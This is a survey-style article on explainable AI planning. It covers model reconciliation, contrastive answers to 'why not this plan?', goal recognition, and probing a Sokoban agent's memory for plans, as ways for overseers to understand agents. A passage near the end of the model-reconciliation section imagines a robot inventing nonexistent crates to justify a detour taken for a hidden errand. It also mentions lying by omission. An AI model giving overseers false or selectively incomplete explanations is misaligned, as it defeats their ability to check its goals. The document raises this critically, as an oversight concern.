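A cooperative agent can explain what it is doing instead of leaving an observer to guess, but a true explanation can still leave the listener puzzled. Suppose crates have fallen on the three leftmost squares of the warehouse's middle row. The robot has to go round them through the fourth column, so its trip to the charger takes eight moves instead of six. It would be correct to report that this is the shortest route, but the overseer's map shows a clear floor with many shorter routes. To explain the detour, the robot needs to tell the overseer about the crates.

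*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) objects that planners in earlier work mostly justified their plans by their own models, which the paper calls a soliloquy. A soliloquy may be enough for a developer debugging a planner whose model they know well. Other people usually understand the task differently, and an explanation that ignores this difference will fail. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues compare the agent to a doctor, who explains a diagnosis one way to a patient and another way to a colleague.

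*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes two reasons a person may fail to see that a plan is good. The person may have mistaken beliefs about the task, or may understand the task but be unable to search through the possible plans as a computer can. Model reconciliation addresses the mistaken beliefs. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) treats model reconciliation as one candidate for a general theory of how to explain plans, which the field still lacks.

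### The model reconciliation problem

Let $\mathcal{M}^R$ be the robot's model of its task and $\mathcal{M}^R_h$ the listener's mental model of that same task. $C(\pi, \mathcal{M})$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $\mathcal{M}$, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and $C^*_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. A plan $\pi^*$ needs explaining when it is optimal for the robot but not for the listener:

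$$C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^R) = C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R} \qquad \text{but} \qquad C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^R_h) > C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R_h}$$

An explanation is a set of changes $\mathcal{E}$ to the listener's model after which the plan is optimal there too:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{M}}^R_h = \mathcal{M}^R_h + \mathcal{E} \qquad \text{and} \qquad C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}^R_h) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}^R_h}$$

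The listener's model is the robot's estimate of what the person believes, written in the same format as the robot's own model. PDDL is the standard language for planning models, but Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) remark in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head".

An explanation that shows the plan is optimal, and not merely workable, answers every possible foil at once, because the listener should then be unable to think of a better plan. A listener with one particular alternative in mind often needs less explanation, and *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) starts from questions about such alternatives instead.

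#### The Fetch robot

The standard example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Before it moves, it has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the torso as well. A person who has not read the manual knows none of this:

| Action | Robot's model | Listener's model |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Needs a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Needs neither |
| Tuck | Tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Tucks the arm |
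| Crouch | Lowers the torso | Lowers the torso |

The robot has to carry a block from one place to another, and the listener knows this. Its best plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. The tuck looks like a waste of time to the listener, who thinks that picking up the block, moving and putting it down should be enough. Chakraborti and colleagues explain the plan by telling the listener one fact, that moving requires a tucked arm. The listener can then see that the three-action plan fails and that no working plan is shorter than the robot's.

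The two models differ in three facts, so there are eight combinations of facts that the listener might have learned. If every action costs 1, they work out as follows:

| What the listener has learned | Cheapest plan, in actions | The robot's four-action plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | Works, but is too long |
| Moving needs a tucked arm | 4 | Optimal |
| Moving needs a lowered torso | 4 | Seems to fail |
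| Tucking lowers the torso | 3 | Works, but is too long |
| Moving needs a tucked arm and a lowered torso | 5 | Seems to fail |
| Moving needs a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | Optimal |
| Moving needs a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | Optimal |
| All three facts | 4 | Optimal |

More information about the task can invalidate an earlier explanation. A listener who knows only that moving requires a tucked arm accepts the plan. If the same listener later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan seems to lack a crouch.

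### Four kinds of explanation

In their 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues define four kinds of explanation and compare them by whether they are complete (the explanation makes the plan optimal in the listener's model), concise, and monotonic. A monotonic explanation stays valid whatever else the listener learns about the robot's model.

| Explanation | What the robot tells the listener | Complete | Concise | Monotonic |
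|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plan patch | Every difference in the actions that the plan uses | No | Yes | No |
| Minimally complete | The fewest facts that make the plan optimal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest facts that make the plan optimal and keep it so | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A plan patch can fail to explain the plan. In the warehouse, the robot and the overseer agree about how every move works and disagree only about where the crates are, so a plan patch would be empty. A minimally complete explanation would mention all three crates, because each blocks a six-move route. It would leave out a fourth crate in the bottom-right corner, because that crate doesn't affect the trip.

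For Fetch, the single fact that moving requires a tucked arm is a minimally complete explanation. A minimally monotonic explanation needs two facts. Chakraborti and colleagues use the facts that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The table of combinations shows that the second fact also works when paired with the requirement that the arm be tucked. The theory doesn't rank explanations of equal length, but people may prefer some over others. Sreedharan and colleagues mention that in an earlier study of theirs, people tended to prefer explanations about the effects of actions.

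The right kind of explanation depends on how long the overseer will work with the robot. A minimally complete explanation is enough for approving one plan. An overseer who watches the same robot for months will keep learning about it, and an explanation that later facts can overturn may reduce their trust in the robot.

### Searching for the explanation

To find these explanations automatically, a program turns each model into a set of facts. For Fetch, one fact is "move has the precondition hand-tucked" and another is "tuck has the effect crouched". Other facts describe the starting state, the goal and the cost of each action. The difference between two models is the set of facts that appear in only one of them.

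The method treats the goal like any other part of the task model. If the overseer thinks that the warehouse robot is going to the shelf, the robot can correct this by removing "robot at the shelf" from the overseer's version of the goal and adding "robot at the charger". Both changes are needed, because the removal alone would leave nothing to achieve and the addition alone would require the robot to be in two places at once. So the method can in principle communicate a goal by copying it from the robot's model.

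The search for a minimally complete explanation starts with the listener's model and changes facts in it to match the robot's model, trying single changes first, then pairs, and so on. For each altered model, a planner finds the lowest possible plan cost, and the search stops at the first model in which the robot's plan has that cost. To save time, the program first tries changes that affect an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the listener would currently expect.

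The search for a minimally monotonic explanation instead starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of differences that the robot can leave unmentioned. The plan must stay optimal whichever of these differences the listener discovers. The explanation includes all the others. If leaving out a set of differences could make the plan suboptimal, the program can skip every larger set that contains it. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences, this cut the number of models to examine from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

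Sreedharan and colleagues tested the search on standard planning problems, creating each listener's model by deleting random parts of the planner's. The explanations were much shorter than the full list of differences between the models in some problems, but not in others. In block-stacking problems with ten differences, minimally complete explanations had two or three facts and minimally monotonic ones had three to five. In planetary rover problems with ten differences, both kinds needed only one or two. But in delivery problems with only five differences, minimally complete explanations needed four or five. Plan patches were less concise than the theory suggests, listing nine or ten of the ten differences for the rover and all five for deliveries.

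The search slows sharply as the number of differences between the models grows. One block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. A faster version skips the full optimality test. It accepts an explanation if the plan works in the altered model, every action in the plan serves some later purpose, and either the plan has become more efficient there or the listener's own plan has stopped working. In two of the delivery problems, this version stopped after three facts when a complete explanation needed five. Random deletions are also a crude approximation of people's mistakes, so these figures are better evidence about the computation than about how long explanations would be in practice.

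### When the agent does not know what the listener believes

The search needs the listener's model as an input, but the robot cannot directly access a person's beliefs. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot knows the mental model of the person it helps, because describing the whole model would be cumbersome for that person. Chakraborti and colleagues explicitly assumed in 2017 that the model was known so they could concentrate on generating explanations, and the group has since worked on several ways to relax that assumption.

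One approach lets the robot be unsure whether the listener knows particular facts. With $k$ such facts, the listener could have any of $2^k$ models. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot that searches a damaged building while its commander stays outside. The robot is unsure whether the commander knows about each of two paths, knows that the robot can't use its hands, and knows that clearing rubble requires hands. These four uncertainties give sixteen possible models. The robot then looks for one explanation that works in all of them, called a conformant explanation.

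The program can do this without examining all sixteen models. It builds one model in which every uncertain fact makes the task as easy as possible and another in which they all make it as hard as possible. If the plan works in the hardest model, it works in all of them, and if it is also optimal in the easiest model, it is optimal in all of them. Checking these two extremes took 292 seconds for sixteen models, while finding a separate explanation for each took 936 seconds. The same technique can produce one explanation for several listeners who believe different things.

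A conformant explanation may include things the listener already knows, which can be annoying. The robot can avoid this by asking first. In the damaged building, it asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. If the answer is yes, the robot's plan is already optimal in every model the commander could still have, so it doesn't need to explain anything.

Sreedharan and colleagues' book includes two further suggestions for a robot that has no estimate of what the listener believes. The first is to show plans to a group of people, give them various facts about the robot, and record which steps make sense to them. A classifier trained on their answers predicts which facts a new listener would need, but this works only if the new listener resembles the people in the group. The second is to assume that the listener has a simplified version of the robot's model, and to add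 only the details needed to show why the alternatives the listener proposes would fail.

The assistive-robotics paper instead uses a language model to predict where the person and the robot disagree, based on the person's question and the robot's records. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the robot's model may be the incomplete one, and proposes a dialogue in which either side can correct the other. Sreedharan and colleagues also accept that a robot's model can be wrong and expect a full explanatory dialogue to include corrections from the human.

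All these methods reduce the robot's dependence on a correct guess, but none removes it. If the listener's real model is not among the possibilities the robot considers, a short explanation can leave out the one fact the listener lacked.

### Changing the plan instead of explaining it

The agent can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the listener expects. This is explicable planning. The agent looks for a plan that works in its own model and is as close as possible to a plan the listener would consider sensible. In one version, Sreedharan and colleagues add the plan's cost to a penalty for its distance from the nearest expected plan:

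$$\min_{\pi} \left[ C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^R) + \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_h} f\big(\mathcal{D}(\pi, \pi')\big) \right]$$

Here $\Pi_h$ is the set of plans the listener expects, $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between two plans, and $f$ is any function that increases with distance. A simple choice for $\mathcal{D}$ is 1 minus the share of actions the two plans have in common. The Fetch robot's plan has four distinct actions, and three of them appear in the plan the listener expects, so the distance is 0.25. Other measures compare the states the plans pass through, or which actions make later ones possible.

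An explicable plan fits what the observer already believes but, unlike a legible plan, need not reveal the goal. For example, if the warehouse robot starts its trip to the charger with two upward moves on an empty floor, those moves are explicable but not legible.

Sometimes no fully explicable plan exists. Fetch cannot move safely without tucking its arm, whatever the listener expects. In other cases an explicable plan exists but is inefficient. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical study that shares its main title with the 2017 paper, measured the trade-off for a robot in a damaged building. It included balanced plans, which are somewhat less efficient than the robot's best plan but need less explaining.

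| Plan | Average facts in the explanation | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | None | 16 |

Not having to tell the commander two or three facts roughly tripled the cost of the plan. That could be worth it if the commander is busy or the radio link is poor. But an explicable plan also leaves an overseer's mistaken belief in place, a drawback not included in these costs. A commander who never hears that a corridor has collapsed may send someone else down it.

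### Do people explain and understand plans this way?

The 2018 study was the first to try these explanations on people. Its two experiments used the damaged building, where rubble had blocked some paths. The robot inside had an accurate map, and the commander outside had an outdated one.

In the first experiment, participants played the role of the robot. They saw both maps and the robot's plan, and had to mark changes on the commander's map to convince the commander that the plan would work and was the best available. Each participant did this for 12 plans. Twelve participants received only these instructions, and another ten were also told to use as little information as they could.

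Sreedharan and colleagues had predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details on their own, but in the group without a limit, most explanations were model patches, listing every difference between the maps. Most explanations in the other group were minimally complete. The first group may have seen no reason to be selective because the maps had few differences and nobody was in a hurry.

Participants largely agreed that map changes were necessary to explain their plans, but they were less sure that the changes were sufficient. Many added written comments, some of which compared the cost of the plan with the cost of alternatives. The experiment is weak evidence that people naturally explain plans by pointing out differences between models, because the experimenters had shown participants how to mark changes on a map and asked them to do so. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this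 priming. The experiment is better evidence about how much people choose to say when they explain plans this way.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, the player saw the robot's plan and had to decide whether it was optimal or merely workable. Players gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They could also pass. To discourage guessing, the rules set a penalty of 400 points for accepting a plan that could not be carried out. Players were paid \$10 and could earn up to \$10 more for a high score.

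When the robot was following its own best plan, a player who asked for an explanation received a model patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation, chosen at random. Chakraborti and colleagues report that players who asked were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice". Even on maps where a plan patch could show only that the plan would work, players generally did not mistake it for proof that the plan was optimal. Most players found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the game.

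The theory did less well at predicting when people would want an explanation. Players asked for one about a third of the time even when the plan was optimal on their map. When the plan was not optimal, about 40% of the time they didn't ask for one. The researchers attribute the unnecessary requests to the game rewarding caution and to the difficulty of checking a plan by eye. They think the missing requests also reflect the limits of what people can work out. The percentages are rough because they are based on 447 plans, but 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen only 324.

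*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites the group's studies as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans, but the studies support a narrower claim. The accuracy figures cover only players who asked for an explanation, so they do not measure how much the explanations improved anyone's judgement. Because every plan in the game could be carried out and every explanation was true, players' growing trust was justified, and the experiment could not show whether they would have noticed a bad plan or a false explanation.

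More importantly for an overseer who wants to know an agent's goal, the human and the robot differed only in their maps. The researchers note that a robot's goals could also differ from what the human expects, and that their algorithm would handle this in the same way, but they showed every player the robot's destination at the start. People's ability to understand that a corridor is blocked doesn't establish that they would understand, or believe, a correction about the robot's goal.

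### What the method takes for granted

Model reconciliation explains a plan using facts from the agent's model, so the agent must have a model that includes an explicit goal. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues covers only explanations of plans for a given problem and sets aside how an agent comes to have its goals. The group has extended the method to Markov decision processes, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning may still have no explicit goal.

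The basic method also assumes that the listener can find the best plan in any model, as the planner can. Most people can't, as their requests for explanations of already optimal plans suggest. Sreedharan and colleagues reply that one can loosen the test so that a plan need only come within some margin of the lowest cost in the listener's model, or beat a short list of plans the listener is likely to think of. The search stays the same, but choosing the margin or the list would require a good account of how people plan, and in their book they say that the field is still far from having one.

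Finally, the agent has to tell the truth. The search guarantees this by allowing only changes that bring the listener's model closer to the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that without this restriction, a planner could generate explanations that are false according to the robot's own model. They consider this both a serious ethical concern and a research topic, and a later chapter of the book covers when an agent might lie for the benefit of a team. Even with the restriction, a robot that says as little as possible exploits what the listener doesn't know, which Sreedharan and colleagues admit could count as lying by omission.

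The listener cannot tell from an explanation whether the restriction was followed. Suppose the warehouse floor is clear and the robot takes the eight-move route because it has another errand in the fourth column. If it reports three crates that do not exist, the route becomes optimal in the overseer's model, and the false explanation passes the test for completeness just as a true one would. The overseer can check for crates by looking at the floor, but checking what the robot reports about its goal requires reading the planner's problem file, and a trained network doesn't have one.

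## Answering "why not this other plan?"

An overseer who doubts an explanation can propose another plan and ask what is wrong with it. If the warehouse robot's explanation for its eight-move trip to the charger is that crates are in the way, the overseer can point to a six-move route and ask why the robot doesn't take it. A good answer has to address that route specifically, for example by naming the blocked square. Finding that answer requires working out what would happen if the robot tried the alternative, which usually means planning again.

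### The alternative behind the question

The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that every "why" question contains an implicit "rather than." *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) starts from this claim. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated the idea with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he said it was because the money was there. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything.

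Knowing the foil also shortens the answer because, as the philosopher Peter Lipton pointed out, the explainer needs to give only what differs between the two cases, not the full causal history. In a 2019 survey of the social sciences, the computer scientist Tim Miller concluded that people expect explanations to be contrastive and selective.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) turns this into a procedure for belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that store their goals and the ways of achieving them as a tree. In one example, an agent wants coffee, which it can get from a colleague's office, a shop, or the kitchen, where it needs a staff card. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. For the question "why did you fetch your own card?", the procedure gives six reasons, including that the agent wants kitchen coffee and that the colleague is out. It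 gives only two for "why your own card instead of someone else's?", namely that the agent has its own card and prefers to use it.

The method uses the foil to remove any reason that applies equally to both actions. If the questioner doesn't name a foil, it keeps every reason that would count against at least one possible foil. In an experiment with people, Winikoff found some evidence that they preferred contrastive answers and that these answers increased trust. But explanations in general had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none.

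The foil here is a single action. Someone who questions a plan may have a complete alternative in mind, but more often they have only part of one, such as "use the other robot" or "refuel earlier". A partial foil is a constraint that many different plans could satisfy, so the explainer has to fill in the rest before comparing it with the original plan.

### Turning a question into a planning problem

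Benjamin Krarup and colleagues developed a method for answering such questions in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. To find out what people ask, they first showed fifteen participants videos of plans in three scenarios. The participants came up with 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". The researchers sorted 151 of the questions into seven types, each implying a constraint on a new plan.

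| Question | Times asked | Constraint on the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why do A, rather than not do it? | 75 | Leaves out A |
| Why do A at this point, rather than B? | 35 | Has B in place of A |
| Why not do A? | 17 | Includes A |
| Why do A before B, rather than after? | 10 | Reverses the order |
| Why do A outside this period? | 6 | Allows A only within the period |
| Why do A at this time, rather than earlier or later? | 6 | Moves A by at least the stated amount |
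| Why not do A during this period? | 2 | Includes A within the period |

Krarup and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the questions were contrastive, but half of those belong to the first type, whose foil is the absence of the action. Almost any question about an action can take that form. The participants also knew the rules of each task. In an earlier study of people watching the strategy game StarCraft, more than 70% of the questions began with "what", which the researchers attributed to viewers trying to uncover hidden information. An overseer who doesn't know what an agent is trying to do may be more like those viewers.

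The next step is to build the constraint into the planner's model of the task. If $\Pi$ is the original planning problem and $\varphi$ is the constraint, the restricted problem $\Pi \times \varphi$ accepts only plans that solve $\Pi$ and also satisfy $\varphi$. Most planners have no way to accept an instruction such as "leave out A", so the method uses bookkeeping facts, much as Ramírez and Geffner did for observed actions:

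- To force an action into the plan, the method adds a fact that only this action makes true, and adds the fact to the goal.
- To forbid an action, it starts with a fact that the action would delete, and requires the fact to be true at the end.
- To replace A with B, it keeps the plan up to that point, applies B and plans afresh from the resulting state.
- To confine an action to a certain period, it adds a precondition that is true only during that period.

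The same planner then solves the restricted problem. A separate program checks the new plan against the original model, so an error in how the problem was restricted can't let through a plan that wouldn't work. The user sees the two plans side by side with their costs and can ask another question about either. Unlike model reconciliation, this method doesn't need an estimate of what the user believes.

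Every plan for the restricted problem is also a plan for the original one, so its lowest possible cost can't be lower:

$$C^*(\Pi \times \varphi) \geq C^*(\Pi)$$

If a foil leads to a better plan, the original plan was not optimal.

### One delivery, three foils

Krarup and colleagues use a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Jerry and Tom. Jerry starts at shelf 3 and Tom at shelf 5. One pallet has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Before a robot can unload at a shelf, one of the robots has to set the shelf up, which it can't do while holding a pallet. Only one robot fits at each shelf.

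The cost of a plan is the time it takes. The optimal plan takes 20 minutes. Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1, then moves on to shelf 2, while Jerry delivers both pallets.

Tom reaches shelf 6 after three minutes and starts setting it up. A user might ask why Tom doesn't instead pick up the second pallet, which is right there. This foil is impossible because both robots would then be holding pallets with no shelf set up, and neither could ever put its pallet down.

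Tom's last move, from shelf 1 to shelf 2, looks pointless because Tom has finished its work. When the planner has to leave that move out, the best plan it finds takes 23.5 minutes. Tom would be in the way at shelf 1, so in the new plan Tom goes back for the second pallet while Jerry waits. The user learns that the original move clears the way for Jerry and saves three and a half minutes.

Suppose the planner had produced the 23.5-minute plan first, as a planner that doesn't guarantee optimal plans might. A user asks why Tom collects the second pallet rather than leaving it. With that action forbidden, the planner finds the 20-minute plan, which is better. There is no good reason for Tom to collect the pallet, so the user should switch plans.

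On larger problems, the constraint added by a user's question can easily lead to a better plan than the original. Krarup and colleagues generated questions at random for standard planning problems and found that many of the resulting constraints improved the plans for the harder ones. In one problem about stacking and transporting crates, replacing a single action shortened the plan from 256 time units to 171. The constraint had probably steered the planner away from an unpromising part of its search.

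A constraint can also fail to capture what the user wants to know. If a user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner adds that action but never uses the shelf, and the plan takes 23 minutes. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter version, in which the added action has to contribute to a goal. The resulting plan takes 29 minutes, and in it Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 only to pick it up again. The user learns little from either plan about whether setting up shelf 4 could be useful.

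### When the planner finds nothing

The dead end with two robots whose hands are full is easy to verify, but a planner can also run out of time before it finds a plan. This happened with 86 of the 840 restricted problems in Krarup and colleagues' tests, and none of those 86 was provably unsolvable. An overseer who is told "there is no such plan" needs to know whether the planner has ruled out the foil or run out of time.

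*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* addresses this for systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a car that speeds up between commands. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a problem has a solution. The thesis therefore adds bounded reachability analysis, which checks whether any behaviour within set limits could reach the goal. If none can, the foil is impossible within those limits.

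The thesis also covers questions about a plan as a whole, such as why it isn't shorter. The method is to plan again with progressively tighter limits. In one example, a car has to travel at least 30 units and stop. The planner has it accelerate for one unit of time, coast for 30 and brake for one, which takes 32 in all. Under the model's rules, the car could accelerate for half the distance and brake for the other half, which would take only about 11. Asking for a shorter plan would show that the first was a poor choice.

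### What users thought of the comparisons

Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to use their system to understand the warehouse plan. Ten saw each pair of plans with the differences highlighted and the costs shown. The other ten saw pairs without these aids. The first group asked more questions (an average of 5.1, against 3.7) and was more satisfied with the explanations (a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3).

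This is evidence that highlighting differences helps people feel they understand a plan. It doesn't show that contrastive answers work better than other kinds, because both groups received them. The study also didn't test what anyone had understood. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, is too small for a comparison of 20 people. It is consistent with a test that treated each person's several ratings as independent.

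Several participants wanted to know the logic behind an action, and some asked for an explanation in sentences. Two plans and their costs show that a foil is worse, but the user still has to work out the reason, which is that Tom would be blocking Jerry. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) proposes an algorithm that compares two plans and narrates only the differences, which would help with the wording.

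### What a rejected alternative reveals about the goal

Everyone in the warehouse example knows where the pallets have to go, so the answers explain only the means. Winikoff's filter shows why this is typical. It leaves the agent's wish for kitchen coffee out of the answer to "why your own card instead of someone else's?" because either card would serve that wish. The answer would include the wish if the question were "why fetch your card instead of going to the shop?" An overseer who wants to learn an agent's goal should therefore choose a foil that would serve a different goal.

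Foils can also reveal what an agent is willing to give up. Merhout and Inclezan study agents that follow written rules of conduct, which they call policies (not the policies of reinforcement learning). An agent receives penalty points for breaking a rule. In their example, a program that schedules nurses receives more than five points for understaffing a shift and three for ignoring a nurse's preference.

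A user asks why Howard doesn't have the day shift on 8 February. The program adds the constraint that he must have it, solves the problem again and looks for broken rules. It reports that Yanni, who prefers days, would have to work that night. The user learns more from this than from an overall score for the schedule, because it identifies who would be worse off.

The report also states that "all possible schedules" would break some rule, but the program had not established this because it stopped searching after a time limit. The report does note that other schedules might break different rules. In a survey of 12 people, nine said this explanation made sense on first reading, and five wanted more information.

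The user can look up the penalties in this program. When nobody has written them down, an agent's choices between alternatives provide evidence about them. Suppose the warehouse robot takes a dry route of eight moves when it could have taken a six-move route across one wet square. If it minimises the number of moves plus some fixed cost $w$ for each wet square, then

$$8 \leq 6 + w, \quad \text{so} \quad w \geq 2$$

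On another trip, the robot crosses a wet square when the shortest dry route would have taken four more moves, so $w$ is at most 4. The overseer now knows roughly how much the robot avoids water, without having seen its cost function. But the estimate assumes that the robot weighs only moves and wet squares, so it is invalid if the robot took the longer route to run an errand.

### Asking the observer instead

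An overseer using a goal recogniser can also ask it a contrastive question, such as "why do you think the robot is going to the charger and not the shelf?" Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, developed a method for answering it. The weight of evidence measures how strongly observations $O$ favour one goal $g$ over another goal $g'$:

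$$\mathrm{woe}(g/g' : O) = \log \frac{P(O \mid g)}{P(O \mid g')} = \log \frac{P(g \mid O)}{P(g' \mid O)} - \log \frac{P(g)}{P(g')}$$

If the two goals were equally probable beforehand, the last term is zero, and the recogniser's probabilities are enough to calculate the weight. A weight of zero means the observations favour neither goal. For the warehouse robot, the weight in favour of the charger is 0 after each of the two upward moves. It rises to about 1.4 after the step to the left, when the charger's probability reaches 81%.

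The method calculates this score after each action. To answer "why this goal?", it picks the action with the highest score, which for the warehouse robot is the step to the left. To answer "why not that goal?", it picks the action with the lowest score, ignoring actions taken before the goals could be told apart. It then returns to the state before that action and plans a route to the rejected goal. The first step of that route is the counterfactual action, or what the agent would have done if it had been pursuing that goal. For the robot, the answer might be "It moved left. If it were going to the shelf, it would have moved right."

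The planner could equally have chosen up as the counterfactual action, since moving up from the centre also starts a shortest route to the shelf. That would make a poor explanation because moving up is also consistent with heading for the charger. Alshehri and colleagues acknowledge a similar case, in which the counterfactual action is also part of a longer route to the goal the recogniser predicted.

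The method also tends to cite whatever the agent did last when the agent heads steadily for its goal, because each move's score includes the evidence from all the earlier moves. In the paper's main example, the scores for goal 2 over goal 1 after four successive moves are 0.28, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.85, so the method cites the last move as the best reason for predicting goal 2. Subtracting the previous score from each shows that the moves added 0.28, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.16. The most informative move was therefore the first, where the agent turned away from goal 1.

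#### How people used the explanations

Alshehri and colleagues based the method on how people explain their own guesses about goals. They collected 828 usable explanations from people watching Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes to marked locations, and found that people often pointed to one revealing action. They also asked three graduate students to pick the most important actions in 15 Sokoban scenarios. The method's choices fully matched the students' in 11 scenarios for "why" questions, 14 for "why not" questions, and 11 for counterfactual actions.

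In a second study, 65 people watched part of a Sokoban game, saw the recogniser's output and predicted the player's goal. Those who also saw explanations predicted it better (p = 0.03). They rated the recogniser as more reliable and safer, but the differences in how confident they felt and how predictable they found it were not statistically significant.

The third study was larger and closer to a real overseer's work. In eight scenarios, 280 people looked at a ship's track on a map, judged which of three ports the ship was heading for, and decided whether the coast guard should intercept it. The first group worked without a recogniser, and the second saw only the recogniser's predictions. The third also saw the key actions behind each prediction, and the fourth saw the counterfactual actions as well.

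On the choice of port, people who saw only the predictions did worse than people with no recogniser (p = 0.002). People who saw the full explanations did much better than those who saw only the predictions, but not significantly better than those with no recogniser (p = 0.1). The explanations may have done little more than undo the harm caused by the predictions. The explanations also took time to read, and both groups that received them were slower.

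People who saw only the key actions accepted wrong predictions about the port more often than people who saw no explanation. Adding the counterfactual actions reduced this over-reliance and also made people less likely to reject correct predictions. An explanation that gives only the evidence for a conclusion can make a wrong conclusion more convincing. Describing what the ship would have done otherwise gives people something to check against the map.

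None of this helped with the decision about the coast guard, where the four groups did equally well (p = 0.98). Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the task was too demanding, since people had to consider prohibited areas, surveillance zones and lost signals together. The group with the full explanations still scored higher on all four measures of trust in the recogniser than the other groups that used it.

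## Finding plans and goals inside a trained network

A goal recogniser cannot tell an agent's possible goals apart until the agent's actions fit one better than another. With the warehouse robot, that can take until the fifth of six moves. But if the robot already has the charger as its goal when it starts, its activations may encode that goal from the first move. An overseer who could read the goal from the activations would know it sooner, and would not have to assume that the robot avoids wasted moves.

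Reading the network might also distinguish between goals that have produced the same behaviour so far. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) warn in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that tests of behaviour can miss goal misgeneralization. An overseer with access to the activations can change one of them and see whether the robot goes somewhere else, which an onlooker can't do.

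### An agent trained without a model of its world

Much of the evidence comes from an agent that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The player must move four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. In the usual training setup, the agent gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

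Guez and colleagues introduced the agent's network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. It is a recurrent network, so it keeps a memory from one step to the next. The memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Only the memory changes between ticks, while the board stays the same.

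Guez and colleagues trained the DRC agent by model-free reinforcement learning, so no part of the network was designed to predict what an action would do. Researchers had usually defined planning as choosing actions using an explicit model, as the game-playing agent MuZero does, and by that definition the DRC could not plan. Yet it rivalled MuZero at Sokoban, and it solved more levels when it had to wait before its first move. Guez and colleagues took this as a sign of planning, but many learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

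In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examine a network's memory to determine whether the agent plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition doesn't require an explicit model of the environment.

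### Reading a plan with probes

Bush and colleagues first had to guess what a plan in this network would look like. What happens on a Sokoban square depends only on the squares next to it, so they guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They chose two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square later in the level and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
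- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square later and, if so, in which direction the next box will go.

Each concept labels every square as up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so nobody can work them out from the board alone. The researchers let the agent finish each level and then labelled the earlier positions.

They next trained linear probes to predict the labels from the memory. If $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square, the probe gives each label $k$ the score

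$$\ell_k = w_k^\top g$$

and predicts the label with the highest score. Training sets the weights $w_k$. With five labels and 32 numbers, a probe has only 160 weights, too few to work out a Sokoban solution by itself.

A probe can still succeed even if the network hasn't represented anything. Suppose the warehouse robot's camera image includes its battery gauge. A probe could learn to predict a trip to the charger from a low battery reading, even if the network didn't use the gauge. Bush and colleagues therefore trained baseline probes on the raw board, and the probes trained on the network's memory did far better. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the baseline probes a lot but the memory probes very little. The network apparently stores what will happen on a square at the matching place in its memory.

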